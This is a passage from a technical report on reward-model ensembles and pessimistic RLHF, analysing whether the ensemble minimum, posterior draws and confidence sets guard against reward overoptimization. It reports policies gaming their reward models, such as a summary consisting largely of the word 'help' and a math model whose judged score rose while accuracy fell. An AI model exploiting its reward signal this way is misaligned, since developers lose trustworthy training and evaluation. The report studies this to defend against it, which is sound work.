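| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four TL;DR comparisons. On AlpacaFarm, which Coste and colleagues had also used, it did better, but only by keeping the policy at about its original level. To limit the total size, Ono and colleagues made each ensemble member smaller than the single reward model. The smaller size does not explain the worst result, 6.1%, because three full-sized members gave 5.9%. One sample summary from that policy consists largely of the word "help". Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

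Other experiments used evaluators that differ much more than models trained with different seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems using the average judgement of four models from different families as its reward. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but diversity again delayed overoptimization without preventing it. With longer training, the average judgement kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell.

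Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared aggregation rules by using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The minimum selected a correct answer 10.8% of the time, the mean 10.0%, and the best single judge 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Averaged over all the judges, using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). In a separate test, four judges reduced the variance of the error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

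Worst-case training can also be too cautious when it doesn't use an ensemble. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) considered every reward function within a certain distance of one learned reward model. Maximizing the worst-case value gave a peak gold score of 0.79, compared with 1.27 for ordinary training with GRPO, a standard algorithm. Minimizing the worst-case regret, which does not penalize a policy for low rewards that no policy could avoid, gave 1.43.

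Evidence from larger reward models is scarce. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating reward uncertainty on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but limits its LoRA ensembles to 4 billion because of the computation required. Coste and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues trained policies against the minimum of reward models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested the minimum in best-of-n selection with up to 3 billion. At these sizes, there is good evidence that several reward models are usually better than one in best-of-n selection, but little evidence that the minimum is better than the mean. In reinforcement learning, the minimum has worked well in experiments with simulated rewards when combined with a KL penalty. It is not yet known whether it would also work well with large reward models trained on human preferences.

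## Whether the ensemble minimum inherits the scenario guarantee

Coste and colleagues argue informally that optimizing the ensemble's minimum score will not lead to overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This condition has to hold for every response the policy might produce, but the member that satisfies it can differ between responses. If the condition holds, the policy's average minimum score is no higher than its true return.

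Even so, the true return can fall during training. In the earlier toy example, three models gave response A scores of 3, 3 and −1 and response B scores of 1, 1 and 1. Suppose the true values are 3 for A and 1 for B, so that neither response's minimum score exceeds its true value. Training on the minimum moves the policy from A to B, which raises its minimum score from −1 to 1 but lowers its true return from 3 to 1.

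The ensemble minimum has problems with all three requirements of the scenario theorem's more precise guarantee: enough independent draws, a single minimum over returns, and a distribution that could have produced the true reward.

### Five reward models certify very little

The most favourable case is a policy that someone fixed before training the five reward models. Its level t can be the lowest of its five returns. The formula for a fixed policy then gives, at β = 0.05,

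ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

With 95% confidence, the policy falls short of t under at most 45% of the distribution.

The bound is weaker if the five models also determined the policy. When the number d of support constraints is known in advance, ε solves

Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(5, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(5−i) = 0.05.

For d = 2 this is (1 − ε)⁵ + 5ε(1 − ε)⁴ = 0.05, which gives ε = 0.66. For d = 5 it reduces to 1 − ε⁵ = 0.05, so ε = 0.99.

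When the complexity s is found only after solving, ε(s) comes from the polynomial that Wooding and colleagues use. With five samples, the factor β/N is 0.01. For s = 4 the equation is 0.01 = 5(1 − ε), so ε = 0.998. For s = 3 it is 0.01 · (1 + 4(1 − ε)) = 10(1 − ε)², so ε = 0.97. The full set of values is:

| Models that determine the policy | ε if the number is known in advance | ε if it is found afterwards |
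|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1 |

A language model trained by gradient descent normally belongs in the last row, since its complexity equals the number of samples.

These numbers are high partly because they come with 95% confidence. For a fixed policy, a sixth reward model trained the same way would give a lower return than all of the first five with an average probability of 1/6. If d of the five models determine the policy instead, the leave-one-out bound on this average probability is d/6.

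A developer could instead test the finished policy on new reward models, but certifying ε = 0.05 would take at least 59 of them. Bayesian last-layer models, which Hahami and colleagues describe, need less computation per sample. They keep the network fixed and compute a Gaussian posterior for the final scoring weights, from which one can easily draw thousands of reward functions. The sample size is therefore the easiest of the three problems to fix, although all these draws use the same features and share any error in them.

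### The minimum over responses and the minimum over returns

The sampled program computes a policy's return under each reward function and then takes the lowest return. The ensemble minimum takes the lowest score for each response and then averages these scores over the policy's responses. For any response y and any member j,

minᵢ rᵢ(y) ≤ rⱼ(y).

Averaging both sides over the policy's responses preserves the inequality, so the average of the minima is at most the return under model j. This is true for every j, including the one that gives the lowest return. Therefore

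E[minᵢ rᵢ(y)] ≤ minⱼ E[rⱼ(y)].

The response-level minimum never exceeds the return-level minimum, and it can be much lower. Suppose two reward models give one response scores of (1, 0) and another response scores of (0, 1). Both responses have a lowest score of 0, so every policy gets 0 under the response-level minimum. A policy that gives each response half the time has an expected score of 1/2 under both models, so it gets 1/2 under the return-level minimum. If a third response scores (0.1, 0.1), a policy that maximizes the response-level minimum always gives that response, although the even mix of the first two has a higher expected score under both models.

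The same difference occurs in robust Markov decision processes. In *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove that a planner that looks for the worst reward separately in each state solves the problem for a larger set of rewards, the smallest one that contains the original set and lets the reward in each state vary independently. The response-level minimum goes further, because it also lets the rewards of different responses to the same prompt vary independently. With 5 models and 10 responses, there are 5¹⁰ ways to take each response's score from one of the models, which gives almost 10 million reward functions, only five of which came from the training runs.

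Gadot and colleagues also show how much a joint limit on the errors can matter. Suppose the true reward vector lies within Euclidean distance α of a known one. A policy's worst-case return is then its return under the known vector minus α‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the Euclidean length of the policy's occupancy measure u. If u sums to one and is spread evenly over 10,000 state-action pairs, this penalty is α/100. Taking the worst case for each pair separately lowers every reward by α, so the penalty is α for every policy and has no effect on which policy is chosen.

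For a policy fixed in advance, the response-level minimum is on the safe side. Any certificate for the lowest of its five returns also holds at the lower, response-level value. The policy that developers actually use is a different matter, because they chose it by solving a different problem. To write that problem as a scenario program, let m(y) be a guaranteed score for each response:

maximize Σ_y m(y), subject to m(y) ≤ rᵢ(y) for every response y and every model i = 1, …, K.

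The solution is m(y) = minᵢ rᵢ(y). A certificate for this program would cover every policy, including one trained to maximize m. If a new reward function gives every response y a score of at least m(y), then each policy's return under that function is at least the policy's average of m(y).

However, this program has one variable for each response, and a violation occurs if the new reward function falls below m(y) on even one response. For a single response, a sixth model scores below the first five with probability 1/6. For 10 responses with independent scores, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. Reducing this probability to 5% would take an ensemble of about 194 models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so d is far too large for any practical number of samples to give a useful guarantee.

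Developers could instead optimize the return-level minimum, which fits the theorem better. As in the sampled program, the resulting policy is optimal for a single weighted average of the reward models. Models that differ only in their seeds are interchangeable before training, so there is no reason to expect one to receive much more weight than the others. The result would probably be close to optimizing the mean score. It would therefore add little protection against a response that only one model overrates, and that protection was the reason for taking a minimum.

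### Random seeds do not produce posterior draws

For a fixed preference dataset, reward models trained with different random seeds are independent draws from the distribution of models that the training procedure produces. A scenario certificate would therefore apply to a model trained with a new seed. It would apply to the true reward only if the true reward were exchangeable with the ensemble members.

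A simple case where the exact posterior is known shows what is missing. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one can draw from the posterior by repeating an ordinary fit, provided each fit adds fresh noise to every label and pulls the weights towards a fresh draw from the prior instead of towards its mean.

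For example, suppose a reward weight has prior N(0, 1), and four measurements with noise variance 1 average 0.5. The posterior mean is 4 × 0.5/5 = 0.4 and the posterior variance is 1/5. In the randomized fit, the estimate is the sum of the four noisy labels and the prior draw, divided by 5. Its mean is 0.4 and its variance is 5/25 = 1/5, matching the posterior. If the ensemble members differ only in their random seed, every member that converges reaches 0.4, because the ordinary fit has a single optimum. The ensemble then has no spread, although the posterior variance is still 1/5.

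The variation among neural networks trained from different seeds need not match a Bayesian posterior. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a known result for extremely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared loss. Over random initializations, the trained network's predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, and the labels determine its mean. Its covariance does not have the form of a posterior covariance, so Zanger and colleagues conclude that the distribution has no Bayesian posterior interpretation as it stands.

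In this limit, the covariance does not depend on the labels and is zero at the training examples. All the networks reproduce the same labels exactly, even if some are wrong. Systematic mistakes by annotators therefore shift every member in the same direction without increasing their disagreement. The result doesn't describe reward-model ensembles exactly, because they use a different loss and finite networks, but their members also share one set of labels.

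Developers can add some of the missing randomness by training each model on a bootstrap sample, a random resample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member all the data because training on less of it led to higher validation loss and worse performance. Resampling also cannot create uncertainty about something that never appears in the data. For example, Osband and colleagues describe an agent that has only ever seen rewards of zero, so every member of a bootstrapped ensemble may predict zero everywhere. They add a different fixed, random function to each network before training, which keeps the members different where there is little data. Zanger and colleagues derive a method that gives exact, independent posterior draws in the wide-network limit. With either method, the prior and the model of human choice still have to be right.

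*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) takes a more favourable view of ensembles, describing the members as different best-fitting solutions. It argues that they can still approximate a Bayesian average well, since computing an accurate predictive distribution does not require samples from the posterior. This is a good argument for using an ensemble to make predictions, but a scenario certificate depends on how often the true reward would be worse than all the sampled ones. A few well-chosen solutions can give an accurate average without having the right frequencies in the tail.

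### How often all five models overrate the same response

We can calculate the effect of shared errors for a single response chosen without looking at its scores. Let eᵢ be model i's score minus the true reward, and suppose the five errors are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance. The minimum score exceeds the true reward only when all five errors are positive.

If the errors are independent, this happens with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If they are identical, it happens with probability 1/2, and using five models is no better than using one.

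If the five reward models are genuine posterior draws, the errors of any two have correlation 1/2. Each error is rᵢ − r\*, with the same true value r\* in all five. Given the data, rᵢ and r\* have the same variance σ², so each error has variance 2σ² and any two errors have covariance σ². All five models overrate the response exactly when r\* is the lowest of the six values, which has probability 1/6 because the values are exchangeable.

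Other correlations require a numerical integral. The table includes an ensemble of 50 for comparison:

| Correlation between errors | All 5 models overrate | All 50 models overrate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.5 (posterior draws) | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Adding models helps considerably when they are posterior draws. At a correlation of 0.8, ten times as many models only halve the probability.

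No one has measured this correlation for the true errors of reward models, because the true reward is unknown. The closest evidence comes from tasks with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate. The reference answer for each pair was the majority vote of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the standard formula for correlated samples, nine such judges provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

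All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, but with independent errors it would almost always have been right. This matters for the ensemble minimum because a response's lowest score is high only when every model scores it highly. The result was similar on a comparison task designed for testing reward models, where the judges' votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. These judges were classifiers, not reward models, so the exact numbers may not transfer. However, they came from different developers, and models that share both pretraining and preference data probably have more errors in common.

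### Shared errors cannot be found from the scores

One might hope to measure the common-mode error and correct for it. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab proved that this is impossible using the scores alone. For a fixed prompt, they write model i's score as

rᵢ(y) = q(y) + bᵢ + eᵢ(y),

where q(y) is the true quality of response y, bᵢ is a constant offset for that model and prompt, and eᵢ(y) is the remaining error, which averages zero over responses.

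To prove this, let h(y) be any function that also averages zero over responses. Replacing the true quality q(y) with q(y) + h(y) and every error eᵢ(y) with eᵢ(y) − h(y) leaves every score the same, because the two changes cancel. The new errors still average zero, and the differences between the models are unchanged, but the true quality and the error that all the models share are different.

Suppose five reward models all give extra credit to answers written as lists. People may really prefer lists, or the models may all have learned the same mistake. The scores are the same either way, so nothing calculated from them, including the minimum, the mean, the variance and the complexity s, can show which explanation is right. Training more models in the same way doesn't solve this problem.

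Outside evidence about quality, such as new human judgements or a program that checks answers, is therefore necessary. Afrin and Shihab show that if this reference has noise of variance τ², the noise is indistinguishable from an additional error of variance τ² shared by all the models. Two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors can correct for this.

They turn this idea into a certificate that works for any fixed rule for combining scores, including the minimum. They tested it on 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, but the bounds were too wide to be informative. They estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

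### Optimization favours shared errors

The calculation for five models assumed that the response was chosen without using the scores, but optimization uses them to choose it. The policy that maximizes E[r(y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref) gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/η). If every model overrates a response by c, its lowest score also rises by c, and optimizing that score multiplies the response's weight by e^(c/η).

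Suppose a response has probability 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, all the models overrate it by 1, and every other response scores zero. Its probability rises to 1.5% with η = 0.2 and to 69% with η = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimizing an imperfect reward, and the error enters through the same exponential factor.

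Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that if the reward models are independent results of a training procedure and the policy optimizes their mean, its true reward approaches that of a policy optimized for the procedure's average model as the number of models grows. Any bias in that average remains. The minimum instead approaches the lowest score the procedure can produce. If the shared error on a response is +2 and the individual errors always lie between −1 and 1, the minimum overrates the response by at least 1 however many models there are.

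Search also makes errors worse when they are independent. Suppose n candidate responses have the same true quality, and five models score each one with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. The table shows the median amount by which the ensemble score overrates the selected response:

| Candidates n | Minimum, independent errors | Mean, independent errors | Either rule, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
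| 10 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.70 | 3.81 |

If the five models' errors are independent, the minimum is more likely than not to underrate the response it selects from up to 21 candidates. With more candidates, all five models will usually overrate at least one of them. If the models' errors are fully shared, using the minimum instead of the mean makes no difference.

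Afrin and Shihab prove a general bound of this kind for the mean. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected amount by which the mean score overrates the selected response is at most

b̄ + √(2v ln n),

where b̄ is the average offset for the prompt and v bounds the variance of the mean's error. (They write K for the number of candidates.) With K models whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, v is σ²(1/K + (K − 1)ρ/K). It cannot fall below ρσ², so adding models removes only the independent part. For five models and 64 candidates, the second term is 1.29σ at ρ = 0 and 2.23σ at ρ = 0.5.

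The proof covers any fixed set of weights, but the minimum is not a fixed weighting because the lowest-scoring model changes from one response to the next. The lowest score is still never above the mean score, so the same expression also bounds how much the minimum overestimates the response it selects. The companion bound, on how much worse that response is than the best candidate, does not follow from this argument, because a wrongly low score from a single model can cause the best candidate to be rejected.

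Even the bound for the mean is hard to apply in reinforcement learning, because the policy changes in response to earlier scores. The bound then requires the errors to be centred on zero given everything that has happened so far, and Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that this can fail when the policy is being trained. A policy that has learned to exploit a shared error produces responses on which the average error is positive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training against four evaluators eventually reduced accuracy, and the model appeared to find strategies that worked on all of them.

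Training is also non-convex, so the final policy is usually not the exact optimum that the scenario program assumes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence. Best-of-n selection came close to this limit on both of their tasks, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (which trains directly on comparisons) fell well short. Stopping short of the optimum may limit how far a policy exploits the reward models, but a theorem about the optimal policy then doesn't apply to the policy the developer has.

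### The minimum as a penalty on disagreement

The best defence of the ensemble minimum is that, even without a scenario guarantee, it can be useful as a penalty on responses about which the models disagree. For five independent Gaussian scores with standard deviation s, the lowest is on average 1.16s below the mean. Optimizing the minimum is therefore similar to optimizing the mean minus 1.16 standard deviations, which discourages the policy from relying on uncertain scores.

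This can make a large difference. Suppose a policy can choose either a familiar response with true quality 1 or any of 100 strange responses with true quality 0. Five models score each response with independent errors, whose standard deviation is 0.2 for the familiar response and 2 for the strange ones. A policy that maximizes the mean score almost always chooses a strange response, because at least one of the 100 is nearly certain to have a mean score above 1. A policy that maximizes the minimum score chooses a strange response only about 40% of the time.

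Reward models also appear to disagree more in the situations where a penalty is needed. Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled summaries during reinforcement learning and measured how similarly different reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training continued, especially when the KL coefficient was low and the models had different pretraining. A rule that penalizes disagreement would therefore have had growing disagreement to penalize. This fits the experiments in which the minimum reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

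However, the penalty shrinks as the errors become more correlated, which is also when averaging removes less of the error. With correlation ρ, the lowest score is on average 1.16√(1 − ρ) standard deviations below the mean. This is 0.82 at ρ = 0.5, 0.52 at ρ = 0.8, and zero when the errors are identical. If the errors on each strange response in the example have a correlation of 0.8, the minimum also selects a strange response almost every time.

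Disagreement also has to be related to error for the penalty to work. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their error.

If the minimum is a penalty, its strength should be a deliberate choice, but in practice it depends on the number of models. The minimum is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean for three models, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, so adding models to get a better estimate also makes the policy more cautious. Subtracting a chosen multiple of the standard deviation from the mean sets the level of caution separately from the number of models, but adds a parameter to tune.

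Selection can also inflate the minimum more than the mean when each is compared with its own average. In the table for independent errors, the minimum of the response selected from 100 candidates is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average minimum, compared with 1.1 for the mean. Afrin and Shihab also found less inflation for the mean in their test with five judges. After they subtracted each rule's average error, the mean overstated quality less than every other rule except one that weights the judges by their error covariances.

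The defence is therefore reasonable, but it is an empirical claim about particular reward models and tasks. Developers can test it by comparing policies trained on the minimum, the mean and an explicit penalty, using human judgements not used to train the reward models. They should not report the lowest score as a level that the true reward is likely to reach.

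## What guarantees pessimistic RLHF can have

### A version to which the scenario theorem applies

The scenario theorem does cover a pessimistic form of RLHF, provided that the developer takes the minimum over the policy's expected scores and uses independent draws r₁, …, r_N from a posterior instead of different random seeds. The program is

maximize t − η KL(π ‖ π_ref) over π and t,

subject to E_π[rᵢ] − E_ref[rᵢ] ≥ t for i = 1, …, N,

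where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, propose this objective for a finite set of reward models. As in the linear program, subtracting the reference policy's score gives all the models a common zero. From here on, let rᵢ stand for the score after this subtraction.

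To solve the program, replace the minimum of the N expected scores with the smallest weighted average of them, using nonnegative weights λᵢ that sum to 1. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so the order of maximizing and minimizing doesn't matter. Fix the weights, write r_λ = Σᵢ λᵢrᵢ, and define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(Σᵢ λᵢrᵢ(x, y) / η) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For each prompt, substituting this definition into the KL divergence gives

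E_π[r_λ] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref) = η ln Z_λ − η KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The last term in the expansion is zero when π = π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the best policy for these weights. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same expansion for a single reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

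The last step is to choose the weights that minimize the average of η ln Z_λ(x) over prompts. This average is a convex function of N numbers, however many responses there are. Its slope in λᵢ is the expected score of model i under π_λ, so a minimizing algorithm moves weight towards the models that score the current policy lowest. At the solution, the policy's expected score is exactly t under every model with positive weight and at least t under the others.

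For example, the two reward models from the previous section give three responses the score pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1). With a uniform reference policy and η = 0.1, each model gets weight ½ by symmetry. The policy then gives the first two responses probability 49.5% each and the third 0.9%, so its expected raw score is 0.50 under both models. Training on the response-level minimum with the same penalty raises the third response's probability to 58% and lowers the expected raw score to 0.27 under both models.

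Fisch and colleagues characterize the solution differently, proving that it is always the optimal policy for one of the reward models. This holds if the set contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a finite list. Suppose there are only two responses, the two reward models score them (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference policy chooses them equally often. The optimal policy for either model scores worse than the reference policy under the other model, so the best choice is to keep the reference policy. That policy is optimal for the equal-weight average of the two models, but not for either model itself.

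For each batch, their training method also fits the policy to a single reward model, the one the policy already matches best, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They tested it on TL;DR summaries with five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary's win rate ranged from 20% to 80%. The ensemble generally did best when the policy's training data did not favour longer summaries, and a single reward model did best when the data strongly favoured them. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run gave no improvement. Deliberately varying a known bias therefore helped, but this is evidence about that choice of models, not about the max-min program.

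### Counting the draws with positive weight

Deleting any or all of the draws with λᵢ = 0 leaves the policy unchanged, because the remaining weights still solve the smaller program. Only draws with positive weight can therefore be support constraints, and their number is an upper bound on the complexity s. This bound may be too high, for instance when two draws are identical, but that only weakens the certificate.

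Wooding and colleagues warn that some numerical solvers return small nonzero weights for slack constraints, which complicates the count, so their toolbox also records how much slack each constraint has at the optimum. The one-at-a-time search removes the draws behind these constraints, because the optimal value is the same without them. The KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique, so comparing optimal values is sufficient in this program and no separate tie-breaking rule is needed.

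If ten of 1,000 draws have positive weight and β = 0.05, the complexity certificate limits the violation probability to about 2.2%. The policy can be any distribution over responses, even one with infinitely many parameters. *A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control* (2025) summarizes the scenario theory for such general decision sets.

However, s can also be large. Suppose each draw has its own independent errors, and the policy can find responses that exploit any draw's errors. The least exploitable average then puts weight on every draw, so s = N and the certificate guarantees nothing. If the rewards are linear in q features, s is at most q + 1, but this bound is useful only when N is much larger than q. For q = 512, the 2008 theorem requires about 11,000 draws at ε = β = 0.05.

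Reinforcement learning finds π_λ only approximately, so the certificate does not automatically apply to a trained language model. The developer can instead sample a fixed pool of responses for each prompt and solve the program exactly for their probabilities. Otherwise, the developer can train the model with reinforcement learning and test it on 59 or more fresh draws of the reward function.

### Cheap draws from a Bayesian last layer

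A Bayesian last layer can supply thousands of draws from one trained reward model, because it treats only the final scoring weights w as uncertain and keeps the rest of the network frozen. For comparison j, let uⱼ be the difference between the features of the two responses, and let pⱼ be the predicted probability of the choice the person made. With a Gaussian prior of variance v on each weight, the Laplace approximation to the posterior is

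w ~ N(ŵ, H⁻¹), where H = I/v + Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) uⱼuⱼᵀ.

Here ŵ is the trained weight vector and H measures how sharply the likelihood and prior decrease as the weights move away from ŵ. Ono and colleagues describe this posterior as an alternative to their own method, which considers the worst weights within a fixed distance of ŵ. The Laplace version lets the weights vary less in directions where the data are informative.

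*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the approximation to a head of about 512 parameters after ordinary training, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for. Once the network has computed a response's features, scoring the response under 1,000 draws of a head that size takes about half a million multiplications, which is negligible next to running the network.

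There is also some evidence that such posteriors help in training. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) used a Laplace posterior over LoRA adapters and found less overoptimization in best-of-n selection than with a single model or an ensemble. In reinforcement learning, this method reached the highest gold score without a KL penalty.

But if the posterior is Gaussian, there is no need to sample it. Let ν be the policy's expected features minus those of the reference policy. The improvement νᵀw is then Gaussian, so its percentile has the closed form from the start of the report, and one can maximize

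νᵀŵ − z √(νᵀH⁻¹ν) − η KL(π ‖ π_ref)

directly. This objective is concave in the policy. Sampling becomes useful again when the posterior has no such formula, as when a developer mixes the last-layer posteriors of several reward models or samples the weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

A harder problem is that the posterior may be wrong. In a direction that no comparison informs, its variance is v, which the developer chose. If v = 1, the standard deviation in that direction is 1, whereas 400 near-tied comparisons with uⱼ of length 1 along the direction would reduce it to 0.1. The policy's caution about unfamiliar responses therefore depends heavily on a setting that the developer cannot check against the data. And if the frozen network gives a good response and a bad one the same features, every draw from the posterior scores them equally.

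Hahami and colleagues point out that a single preference label is the same whether people would prefer the chosen response 51% or 99% of the time. They recommend collecting confidence judgements and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. This would improve calibration on comparisons like those in the data, but would not reveal errors shared by all the sampled reward functions.

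### Pessimism over a confidence set

Another approach treats the true weights as fixed but unknown, so it needs no posterior. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is linear in q known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood, build a confidence set around the estimate, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over the whole set.

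Their guarantee limits regret, which is how much lower the policy's true return is than that of the best policy π\*. If the data cover π\* well, then with probability at least 1 − β the regret after m comparisons is of order

√((q + ln(1/β)) / m).

The constant depends on the coverage and on how large the rewards can be. Zhu and colleagues show that, without pessimism, some problems that satisfy the same coverage assumption have expected regret of at least 0.1 for every m > 1.

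For example, suppose a response has a reward 1 lower than the best response and appears in only one comparison, against that best response. The worse response wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood fit scores it too high, and a policy that maximizes the fitted score selects it. Even a million comparisons between other responses would not correct this error.

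The proof that pessimism helps is short. Let J(π) be the true return and L(π) the lowest return over the confidence set. If the set contains the true weights, L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. The chosen policy π̂ maximizes L, so

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) − L(π\*).

The right-hand side involves only π\*. Errors about other policies do not weaken the guarantee, because L never overestimates their value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives this as the general reason pessimism needs data about only one good policy, whereas ordinary maximization needs data about every policy it might choose.

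With an elliptical confidence set, the objective has nearly the same form as the Gaussian percentile. The worst case over all w with (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ ρ² is νᵀŵ − ρ√(νᵀH⁻¹ν), so only the multiplier changes. But ρ must be large enough that the set contains the whole true weight vector. In the normal approximation, at 95% confidence, ρ is 4.1 for nine features and 23.8 for 512, while the percentile criterion uses z = 1.64. In return, the guarantee holds for every true weight vector in the model and does not require a correct prior.

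The resulting bounds can be very loose. The regret is at most 2ρ√(ν\*ᵀH⁻¹ν\*), where ν\* is the feature difference between π\* and the reference policy. If ν\* has length 1 and lies along the direction with 400 near-tied comparisons, the bound is 0.8 for nine features and 4.7 for 512. Reducing the 512-feature bound to 0.5 would take about 36,000 comparisons along that direction.

The assumptions are also restrictive. Zhu and colleagues' analysis keeps the features fixed, but they acknowledge that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, adjusted them during reward training. In practice, developers can use a related penalty without computing a valid confidence set. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model with a compressed internal representation. They then penalize responses that lie far from the fine-tuned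 model's usual responses in that space, using a distance that accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers. They prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in this space, but a response can be typical of the fine-tuned model and still have a badly estimated reward.

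### Faster rates with a KL penalty

Later work includes the KL penalty in the objective and obtains regret that falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m. The identity used to solve the max-min program explains why. Applied to the true reward, it shows that a policy π̂ falls short of the best regularized objective by exactly η KL(π̂ ‖ π\*), where π\* is now the optimal policy for that objective. If π̂ is optimal for a reward estimate with small errors e(y), this gap is approximately Var(e)/(2η), which is quadratic in the errors. Errors that shrink as 1/√m therefore give regret that shrinks as 1/m.

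*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites upper and lower bounds of this kind for pessimistic learning. Both are proportional to ln M/(ηm), where M measures the number of candidate reward functions, but they use different measures of how well the data cover π\*. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), earlier proofs without pessimism need either data that cover every policy or a factor exponential in 1/η. With η = 0.01, such a factor could be extremely large.

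The faster rate is mainly useful when η is not too small. Ignoring constants, 1/(ηm) is below 1/√m only if m exceeds 1/η², which is 10,000 comparisons for η = 0.01. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the analysis to problems with many steps. It stresses that its guarantee concerns the regularized objective, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still fall well short of the highest possible unregularized return. It is unclear whether pessimism is necessary for large η, and *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) left that question open in November.

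### A minimum over policies trained on separate data

The closest published result to a guarantee for the ensemble minimum itself is in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. Since the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref e^(r/η), DPO treats η ln(π/π_ref) as a reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and fits it to the comparisons directly.

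Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into K disjoint parts and trains one policy on each. In the version they analyse, training also discounts wins as if each response had lost two extra comparisons, so six wins out of eight count as six out of ten. To make the implicit rewards comparable, PEPO subtracts from each member's log-ratio its average over other recorded responses to the same prompt. The final policy is

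π_out(y | x) ∝ minₖ πₖ(y | x) e^(−ζₖ(x)),

where ζₖ(x) is that average. This is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for the lowest implicit reward, so PEPO takes a response-level minimum.

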